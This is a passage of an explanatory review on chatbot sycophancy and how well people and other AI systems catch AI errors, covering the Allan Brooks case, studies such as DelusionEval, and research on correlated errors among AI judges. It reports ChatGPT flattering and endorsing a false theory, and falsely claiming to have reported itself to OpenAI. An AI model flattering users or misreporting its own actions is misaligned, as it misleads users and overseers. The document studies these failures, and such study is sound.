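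### What changed with Gemini

On May 24, Brooks described the theory in a new chat with Google's chatbot Gemini and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The Times attributes this to Gemini receiving the whole scenario in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had helped build it piece by piece.

Brooks had already consulted Gemini once, according to Milton, with questions that he later realized were leading. Gemini replied that if the theory was viable, he would be a genius almost without precedent. This left open whether the theory was viable, but it read like praise, and ChatGPT endorsed it. So consulting a different model with no history of the conversation wasn't enough. It also mattered that Brooks asked the second time how likely an error was, rather than what the discovery would mean.

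Brooks spent the next half hour relaying arguments between the two chatbots, until ChatGPT conceded that the theory was false. It was no more reliable after that. When Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it claimed to have done so and said that people would review the conversation. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that ChatGPT had no way of doing this. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and was looking for faults, yet he found the claim convincing enough that he needed to ask the company whether it had added such a feature.

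The Times also tested whether other chatbots would have done better. Its reporters gave excerpts from the transcript to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted ChatGPT and had not eaten that day. Both models told him his breakthroughs were real and encouraged him to eat.

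Gemini rejected the theory in a fresh chat but went along with it when given part of the transcript. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, from a conversation of more than 5,000 exchanges, so a small part of the history was enough. The difference between Gemini's responses suggests that the history caused much of the change, although the questions differed and the two versions of Gemini may have differed too.

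A larger test suggests that the model matters as well. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm and had newer models answer the same messages. Another model then labeled replies that, for example, endorsed a delusion.

| Replies | Share with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
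| GPT-4o, run again | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |

The drop from 86% to 50% doesn't mean GPT-4o improved. The researchers chose the excerpts because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is more informative because neither model's new replies influenced the choice of excerpts.

The conversation history still affected GPT-5.4. When Moore and colleagues put 100 more messages from the same conversation before an excerpt, delusional content rose by about 4 percentage points. That estimate accounts for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behavior. The labeling method agreed with human judgments only 78% of the time.

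### How models respond to "Are you sure?"

Brooks's conversation was extreme, but many users ask a chatbot whether it is sure. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how reliable the reply is. They gave five models about 5,100 short mathematics problems, half of which were unanswerable because information was missing or made no sense. After each reply they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or suggested that the answer was 36 instead. Linguists call such attempts to fix a problem in a conversation "repair".

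The table covers the problems that had an answer. The ranges reflect the three ways of asking.

| Model | Right answers that stayed right | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

When questioned, GPT-4o, the model behind Brooks's conversation, repeated about 99% of its right answers and 72% of its wrong ones. Phi-4 also mostly repeated its answers, right or wrong. If a user thinks an answer is as likely to be wrong as right, and GPT-4o then repeats it, the chance that it is right rises from 50% to only 58% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.72)).

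DeepSeek had the opposite fault. Its first answers were right 95% of the time, but it abandoned 43% of those right answers when asked only "Are you sure?" Out of 100 problems, that means abandoning about 41 right answers, with only 5 wrong ones to correct. So when DeepSeek changed its answer, the original had been right about nine times out of ten.

GPT-4o rarely changes its answer, but its changes are more informative to a user. Out of every 100 answers, about 3 were wrong at first, and GPT-4o abandoned nearly one of those and slightly less than one right answer. When it changed an answer, the original was therefore wrong about half the time, which is a good reason to check. But the new answer was seldom right, because GPT-4o replaced most of the wrong answers it abandoned with other wrong answers.

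These figures are less precise than they look. GPT-4o's rates for wrong answers come from only about 75 problems. For DeepSeek, the paper's appendix gives an average accuracy of 37% after the follow-up questions, but the rates in the table imply about 62%. Scoring also depended on a specially marked final answer, so a reply that confirmed the answer without repeating it may have counted as wrong.

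A University of Arizona study found that GPT-4o corrected itself much more readily. Kelley reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that GPT-4o was one of four models, out of seven, that fixed every error when given a second chance. Other models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics, where users are also least able to judge the answer.

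A model that keeps its answer when a user merely expresses doubt can still change it in response to a bad argument. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o kept the correct answer in only 27% of cases after three turns of misleading persuasion. The way a user questions an answer may affect the reply as much as whether the answer is correct.

### Agreeing with whatever comes next

Brooks also proposed ideas of his own, and the model should have rejected many of them. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how 17 models respond to suggestions, using multiple-choice medical questions. They offered the possible answers one at a time over several turns, and at each turn the model could keep its answer or switch to the new one.

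Strong models that began with the right answer mostly kept it. GPT-5.2 ended at most 2.5 points below the score it got when it saw all the options at once, while GPT-4o ended 5.5 to 17 points below. The harder test used questions whose options were all wrong, so the model had to keep answering "none of the above". GPT-5.2 did so to the end in 49% to 70% of cases, depending on the set of questions, and GPT-4o in 19% to 41%. The paper also reports how far these rates fell, but seems to measure the fall from the models' accuracy on the original questions, which is not a like-for-like comparison.

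In another version, the model first rejected one wrong option and then received either the right answer or a second wrong one. The table shows how often it changed its answer on difficult cases from a medical journal.

| Model | Accepted the right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47% | 47% |

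Qwen accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, which Guo and colleagues call blind switching, so its agreement is no evidence that a suggestion is right. GPT-4o's agreement is slightly better evidence. If half of a user's suggestions are right, 64% of those GPT-4o accepts will be right, compared with 82% for GPT-5.2.

The experiment's suggestions came without flattery or argument, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Medical exam options are also more sensible than most of what ChatGPT and Brooks discussed. Still, the experiment suggests why his theory could keep growing, since ChatGPT had to reject each new idea separately, and any idea it accepted became part of the conversation history.

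A model's reply to "Are you sure?" is weak evidence. The model might repeat a wrong answer or retract a right one, and few users know which of these their model tends to do. It is better to describe the claim neutrally in a new chat, with memory turned off, and ask what would show it to be wrong. This removes the old history, but the model can still make the same mistakes. For a claim as large as Brooks's, it was more useful to ask what test a stranger could run.

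### What one case leaves open

The transcript shows in detail how errors can build on each other, but not how often this happens. Brooks's case is known because he discovered the error and spoke about it. People who rejected the first flattering reply have nothing similar to report, and those who still believe a false theory don't know that anything went wrong.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that the pattern extends beyond one person. They studied 391,562 messages from 19 users and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. These users had all reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't be used to estimate a rate for users in general.

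One case also isn't enough to separate the causes, because nobody can rerun those three weeks with only one of them changed. The memory feature was new, the conversation was very long, and several of Brooks's friends shared his excitement. OpenAI had also released an unusually flattering update in April 2025, which it said it withdrew within days, before Brooks asked about pi.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. It introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and in August 2025 it released GPT-5, designed to be less sycophantic. Milton reports the company's claim that later work with more than 170 mental health experts cut improper responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%. GPT-5.4's low rate in *DelusionEval* is outside evidence of progress, though it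 is still about one reply in six. Measures aimed at distress would probably do little for a calm user whose budget contains a wrong figure.

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in November 2025. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law list claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition on their page *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. He seeks damages and changes to the product, including warnings and independent audits. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking in a statement to Milton. It had not filed a defense by March 2026.

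In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Brooks's case among them. On August 4, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, but this did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

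## People who check AI answers with the help of another AI

Asking another AI is an obvious way to check a doubtful answer, and a second chatbot eventually helped Allan Brooks see that his theory was false. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people answer questions about facts, bias and the safety of AI systems' actions, alone or with an AI assistant. The assistant barely changed how often people were right overall. But on questions that the assistant's model got wrong, people with an assistant were right much less often than people without one.

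### Three ways of answering

The researchers used 3,957 questions from eight collections. Some asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Others asked about facts or which of two chatbot replies was better. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, giving 35,613 judgments. For each question in each condition, the researchers used the most common of the three answers.

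In the first condition, people worked alone. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person. The table compares each kind of help with working alone.

| Assistant | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
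|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Gemini, smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

"The model was wrong" means that Sonnet or Gemini answered incorrectly when the researchers asked it the same question separately. The advice people saw could differ from this answer, especially on factual questions, where the separately tested models could search the web and the assistants could not.

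People who worked alone gave the right answer to 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Comparing their answers with Sonnet's would have exposed those errors, but they never saw Sonnet's answers, so the 36.7% is also not a detection rate in the usual sense.

### Gains that hide losses

Scaled to 1,000 questions, the results with Sonnet look like this.

| Right answers from | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | Total |
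|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With Sonnet's help, people gained 48 right answers and lost 56. The total fell by just 8, so someone looking only at the total would conclude the assistant made little difference. With Gemini's help, people gained about 73 right answers and lost about 52, so their accuracy improved even though they corrected fewer of the model's errors.

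Of the two columns, the one for cases where Sonnet is wrong matters more for catching errors, because the person may then be the only safeguard. When Sonnet is right, a person who agrees with it doesn't improve the result. People who worked alone gave the right verdict on 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for a household robot, compared with 81.2% for people who had Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for people who had Gemini's smaller questions.

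The list of alternative answers was meant to help people recognize when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. When it was wrong and the right answer was also on the list, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time when choosing between chatbot replies.

In one example, a user asked a chatbot how common eating disorders were in their demographic group. The chatbot gave an answer that made sense only if the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked alone called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the argument that the chatbot had told the truth, and two of the three people who saw the suggestions agreed.

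Gemini split questions into smaller ones and was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself. Splitting a question could also mislead people when Gemini's own answer was correct. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from a chain of birth years, but people saw only the smaller questions. Three people each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

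The comparison has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues recruited people separately for each condition and can't show that assignment was random, so the groups may have differed. Only 11 people answered the robot questions alone. Each kind of help came from only one model, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Still, the pattern holds for individual answers as well as for the votes of three, and it appeared with both assistants.

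An earlier study with a similar method found no such loss. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions where the model had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance. In both studies, people benefited mainly by adopting correct suggestions, but only the later one suggests that assistance made them worse at avoiding the model's errors.

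### When two readers make the same mistakes

A second reader helps only by being right where the first is wrong. Suppose one reader misses a share *p*₁ of errors and another misses *p*₂. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss *p*₁*p*₂. If their mistakes tend to fall on the same items, they have a positive correlation *ρ*, and the share that both miss is larger:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

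*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two readers who miss 10% and 5% of errors. Together they miss 0.5% if their mistakes are unrelated. In the worst case, the weaker reader catches none of the errors the stronger one misses, and together they still miss 5%.

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the mistakes of people working alone and those of a model, and 0.60 between those of two models, Sonnet and Gemini. The people and the two models were each wrong on about a third of the test questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, any two of them would both be wrong on about 12% of questions, but people and Sonnet were both wrong on about 21%, and the two models on about 25%. A person is therefore somewhat better than Gemini for checking Sonnet's answers, even though the people were no more accurate than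 Gemini.

Adding more models helps less than you might expect, because they tend to be wrong on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula counts *k* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, which makes these nine worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, that would have happened on fewer than one question in a thousand.

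Choosing a model from another company offers limited help. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using small programs called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This overlap also depends on how often each model errs on its own, so a less accurate model from a different family can be a worse checker than a more accurate one from the same family.

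*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. As models improve, a second model will probably find fewer errors that the first one missed, because there are fewer to find and the two models more often share those that remain.

A user can find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses both errors.

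### Judging separately

If seeing an AI's answer makes people repeat its mistakes, they could answer without seeing it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers used ten existing datasets rather than running new trials. From more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines, they worked out what each possible pair of people would have decided with the AI. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons where the AI explained its advice.

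The method performed better, but not by catching more of the AI's errors. The next table covers cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Final answer right when people get advice | Final answer right when a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who got advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. A second person sided with a correct AI much more often, but also sided with a wrong one about half the time, because people often find the same cases hard as the AI. Using a second person was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the method would lose its advantage once the AI was right in less than about 53% of cases.

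Whether it also beats using the AI alone depends on how good the people are. The method amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI. It corrects the AI when both people are right and the AI is wrong, and does harm when both are wrong and the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability *a*, each person is right with probability *h*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the method beats the AI when

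*h*²(1 − *a*) > (1 − *h*)²*a*

For people who are right 70% of the time, this holds only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. The limit is lower if people and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same questions, because people are then less likely to be right when the AI is wrong. In the three comparisons that the method lost, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and they did little better than chance.

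The method also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion paper, found that the method needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote among people and was up to 10 points more accurate.

Only one of the ten datasets used a chatbot, and the AI's advice was often a bare verdict or a probability. In half the datasets, people judged the same cases before seeing the advice, which may have made them more likely to keep their answers. These differences could explain why they resisted wrong advice so much better than the people in Shi and colleagues' study, who saw written arguments before giving any answer.

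Another way to combine separate judgments is to decide for each question whether to trust the person or the AI. In Shi and colleagues' study, always picking whichever of the two was right would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. That requires knowing the answers, so the researchers tried rules based on how confident the person and the AI were. Across 260 combinations, the best rule for each was still, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. Using similar rules, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI.

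Confidence worked better in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI rate 1,918 sentences, then sent people the 280 it was least confident about. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and people did better than the AI on those 280 sentences. But people never see the errors the AI makes with high confidence, so this rule does little against the errors that are hardest to notice.

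### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested what an assistant should show people. On the 280 difficult sentences, people did better with search results and website quotations, but no AI verdict, than they did without help. On sentences the AI judged correctly, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right but significantly worse where it was wrong.

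People can check a quotation themselves instead of simply accepting a verdict. When several people voted on each of the 280 sentences with evidence-only help, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%.

The benefit did not last into a later round with more practiced raters, when individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate overall.

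### A hundred errors planted in psychology papers

An AI can also search a text for errors by itself and leave a person to check what it finds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set because they were too easy, so the final set included subtler ones, some made by deleting information.

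The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of the study's preregistration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them, but no system flagged their absence. Park and colleagues found that human readers also tend to miss omissions, so a person and an AI reviewer may well overlook the same ones.

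All 11 systems in Litvak's results missed the same seven errors, which suggests a good deal of overlap, although Litvak describes the systems as surprisingly uncorrelated in what they catch. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been less than one in 5,000, and the expected number of shared misses would have been close to zero.

Litvak did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, or about one for every seven comments. Some of the other comments may point to real flaws in the original papers, and others may be wrong. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, so part of their success may come from the number of comments they made. Anyone who pooled all the systems would also have to check the comments from all of them.

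Another AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions, so small differences between systems mean little. A larger test produced a similar top score. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), and the best system caught 71.6% of them. Combining the results of six models raised this to 83.3%. The best system reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. This helped most with faulty reasoning, where it caught 68.4% of the errors, compared with 36.8% for a single request to review the whole paper.

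Nguyen and colleagues also opened the system to the public and collected votes on its comments. The comments received 1.44 likes for every dislike, so about two votes in five were negative. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

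## How the way of measuring changes the detection rate

Learners reported about 15% of the errors made by the statistics tutor in Li and colleagues' study, while readers in Park and colleagues' study flagged 69% of contradictions. Other studies fall in between, such as *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, in which 639 participants caught 54% of 12 errors, such as invented citations, planted in AI-assisted student writing. These studies differed in their participants, tasks and errors, but the way of measuring can also change the rate a great deal.

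In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI (not a language model). The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten recordings to 0% in the last ten. Afterwards, 12.5% of participants reported the decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it.

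The participants' classifications give yet another figure. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so every correct classification went against its advice. Participants were right 58% of the time, but someone guessing would have overruled the AI half the time, so 58% can't be taken as the share of errors they detected.

### What each method counts

| Method | What it counts | What it misses |
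|---|---|---|
| Report button during a task | Errors that people notice and take the trouble to report | Errors that people notice and quietly avoid |
| Direct question about errors | Errors that people find when asked to look | Whether they would have looked without the question |
| Adoption of a wrong answer | Wrong answers that people end up giving | Whether they had doubts, and what they would have answered alone |
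| Change in confidence | How sure people feel | Whether they doubt the AI or themselves |
| Self-reported trust | A general opinion of the system | Which replies people think are wrong |
| Think-aloud session | Doubts that people voice, and their reasons | Unspoken doubts, and how people behave when nobody is listening |
| Conversation logs | Objections that people type | Doubts they keep to themselves |

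Most research measures whether people rely on a model's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes being skeptical of an answer from checking it and from relying on it. All 18 studies in its comparison examine reliance, but only six examine checking and only two skepticism.

As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people who adopt a wrong answer would have chosen it without the AI. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people an AI's answers to difficult two-option questions. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered each question correctly, so agreement with a wrong AI answer is weak evidence that the AI misled someone. Comparing versions of the same answer is more informative. People agreed more often with both right and wrong answers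 when an explanation was added.

Kim and colleagues also had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 when they agreed with a correct answer. These numbers are small, but they show why a user's confidence isn't good evidence that they checked the answer.

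The participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, but only three answers changed. People can also lose confidence in their own judgment when the AI is at fault. The physicians and students who classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's advice became less confident in those first judgments as the AI got worse, even though their unassisted accuracy did not fall.

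A think-aloud session can show how someone found an error. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a mathematics question about a Go board, then checked its sources and realized that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size. The final answer would have shown only that the participant got it right. But talking through a task for a researcher may make people more careful than they would be at home.

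Self-reported trust is an even less direct measure of detection. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of survey respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Someone can believe this and still miss a particular mistake. Trust can also stay low after the errors stop. PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, describes an experiment with a language model's trivia answers in which trust dropped immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of the answers' reliability. A low trust rating on a later answer may therefore reflect an error several answers earlier.

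### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory turns the detection rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F* into two measures, one of the ability to tell errors from correct statements and one of the general tendency to flag:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and lower rates become negative. The sensitivity *d*′ is 0 for someone who flags errors and correct statements equally often, and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion *c* is positive for someone reluctant to flag and negative for someone quick to flag.

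In Park and colleagues' experiment, readers flagged 15.5% of clean reasoning chains, so *z*(*F*) is about −1.02. The hit rate for omissions was 39.4%, so *z*(*H*) is about −0.27 and *d*′ is −0.27 + 1.02 = 0.75.

| Flaw | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.394 | 0.155 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Contradiction | 0.690 | 0.155 | 1.51 | 0.26 |
| Hallucination | 0.663 | 0.155 | 1.44 | 0.30 |

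Under the theory's usual assumptions, a reader shown one clean and one damaged chain would pick out the damaged one with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. That is about 70% for omissions and 86% for contradictions, compared with 50% for guessing.

Omissions have a higher *c* because the formula measures *c* from the midpoint between clean and damaged chains, and this midpoint shifts when the damage is harder to see. The higher value doesn't mean that readers set a stricter standard for omissions, since they didn't know which flaw they might be facing and the false alarm rate is the same in every row.

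These values are approximations for the group, because each person judged only one chain and so has no individual *H* or *F*. Pooling people who apply different standards can distort the result. For omissions, *d*′ was about 1.25 when the model's verdict matched the scenario's moral label and 0.56 when it didn't. The pooled value of 0.75 is below their average of 0.91.

Small tests of individuals have a different problem. Someone who catches all three errors in a text has an *H* of 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so *H* becomes 3.5/4, or 0.875. It applies the same correction to false alarms and recommends combining several texts, because a few errors can't give a precise estimate.

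### Noticing an error and acting on it

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each rating, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 valid planted errors. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

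If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. This detection rate is close to the 39% for omissions in Park and colleagues' experiment, but the experts' *d*′ is higher (about 1.13, compared with 0.75), mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The 44% depends on the rating cutoff, so the researchers also report how often a planted error got a lower agreement rating than a correct score, which was 77% of the time.

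Experts also caught larger errors more often: 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A researcher can therefore nearly double the detection rate by planting four-point errors instead of two-point ones.

The detection rate also depends on which errors researchers leave out. Dong and colleagues dropped planted errors that people couldn't identify from the video alone. This rule might exclude errors like a mistake that wasn't planted, in which the narrator of one video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first rated the video. One said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

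Experts seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong. They revised 21% of ratings next to planted errors and 17% of those next to correct scores. An expert who rejects a wrong score can keep their own, so leaving a rating unchanged isn't necessarily a failure to act. Of the 312 ratings next to planted errors, about 11 moved toward the planted score, or 17% of those revised. Measuring only adoption would therefore suggest that the errors did almost no harm, although experts had failed to flag more than half of them. The experts may have been hard to mislead because they had already rated the videos, whereas chatbot users seldom work out their own answer before asking a question.

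### What conversation logs leave out

Conversation logs show what people do when no researcher is asking them to look for errors. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Claude Opus 4.6 assessed 100,000 of the English conversations and found a failure in 63%. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

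Users showed no visible reaction to 79% of the failures, but they may have noticed some of them. Most commonly, the user left without getting what they needed, and many of these people may have left because they noticed the problem. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain an objection. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%. The failures include replies that misread the request as well as false statements.

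Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%, and they report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user read the new replies, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice these failures.

An AI judge can count only the errors it recognizes. When Claude and GPT-5.4 worked from the same summaries, they agreed on 94% of the labels for whether a conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. When they read the original conversations instead, they agreed on 86%.

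Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied 24 WildChat conversations in which users challenged a chatbot's errors. Users contradicted the chatbot, tested it with questions they could already answer, asked whether it had made something up, or complained about its performance. In one conversation, ChatGPT kept giving the wrong link for a laptop's drivers, and the user complained about having to find the page without its help. ChatGPT had never checked the link, but it replied that the link might have changed since it last checked.

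Erdal found these conversations by searching for user complaints and repeated apologies from the chatbot. This is a sensible way to study how people object, but it can't produce a detection rate. Users discover a wrong link when they click on it, but someone who accepts a plausible wrong date has no reason to complain, so a search for complaints will never find that conversation. To find the unnoticed errors, someone has to check the replies against another source.

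### When errors are rare

Experiments usually expose people to far more errors than a good model would make. Dong and colleagues changed 34 of 120 scores, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. In the British trial of an AI tutor, by contrast, supervisors flagged about one factual error in every 700 messages.

Psychologists have studied how often people miss rare targets in visual search, such as a weapon in an image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets more often than common ones, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

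Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. This average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Inattention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, link many of the misses to attention drifting away from the search.

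Flagging less often can be reasonable when errors are rare. Suppose a share *p* of texts contains an error, and a reader wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The best criterion is then

*c* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d*′

With a *d*′ of 1.51, the value for contradictions, this reader should catch about 78% of errors when half of the texts contain one, but only about 12% when 5% do, even though the reader is equally skilled in both cases. In practice, missing an error is often worse than checking a text unnecessarily, which would justify flagging more texts.

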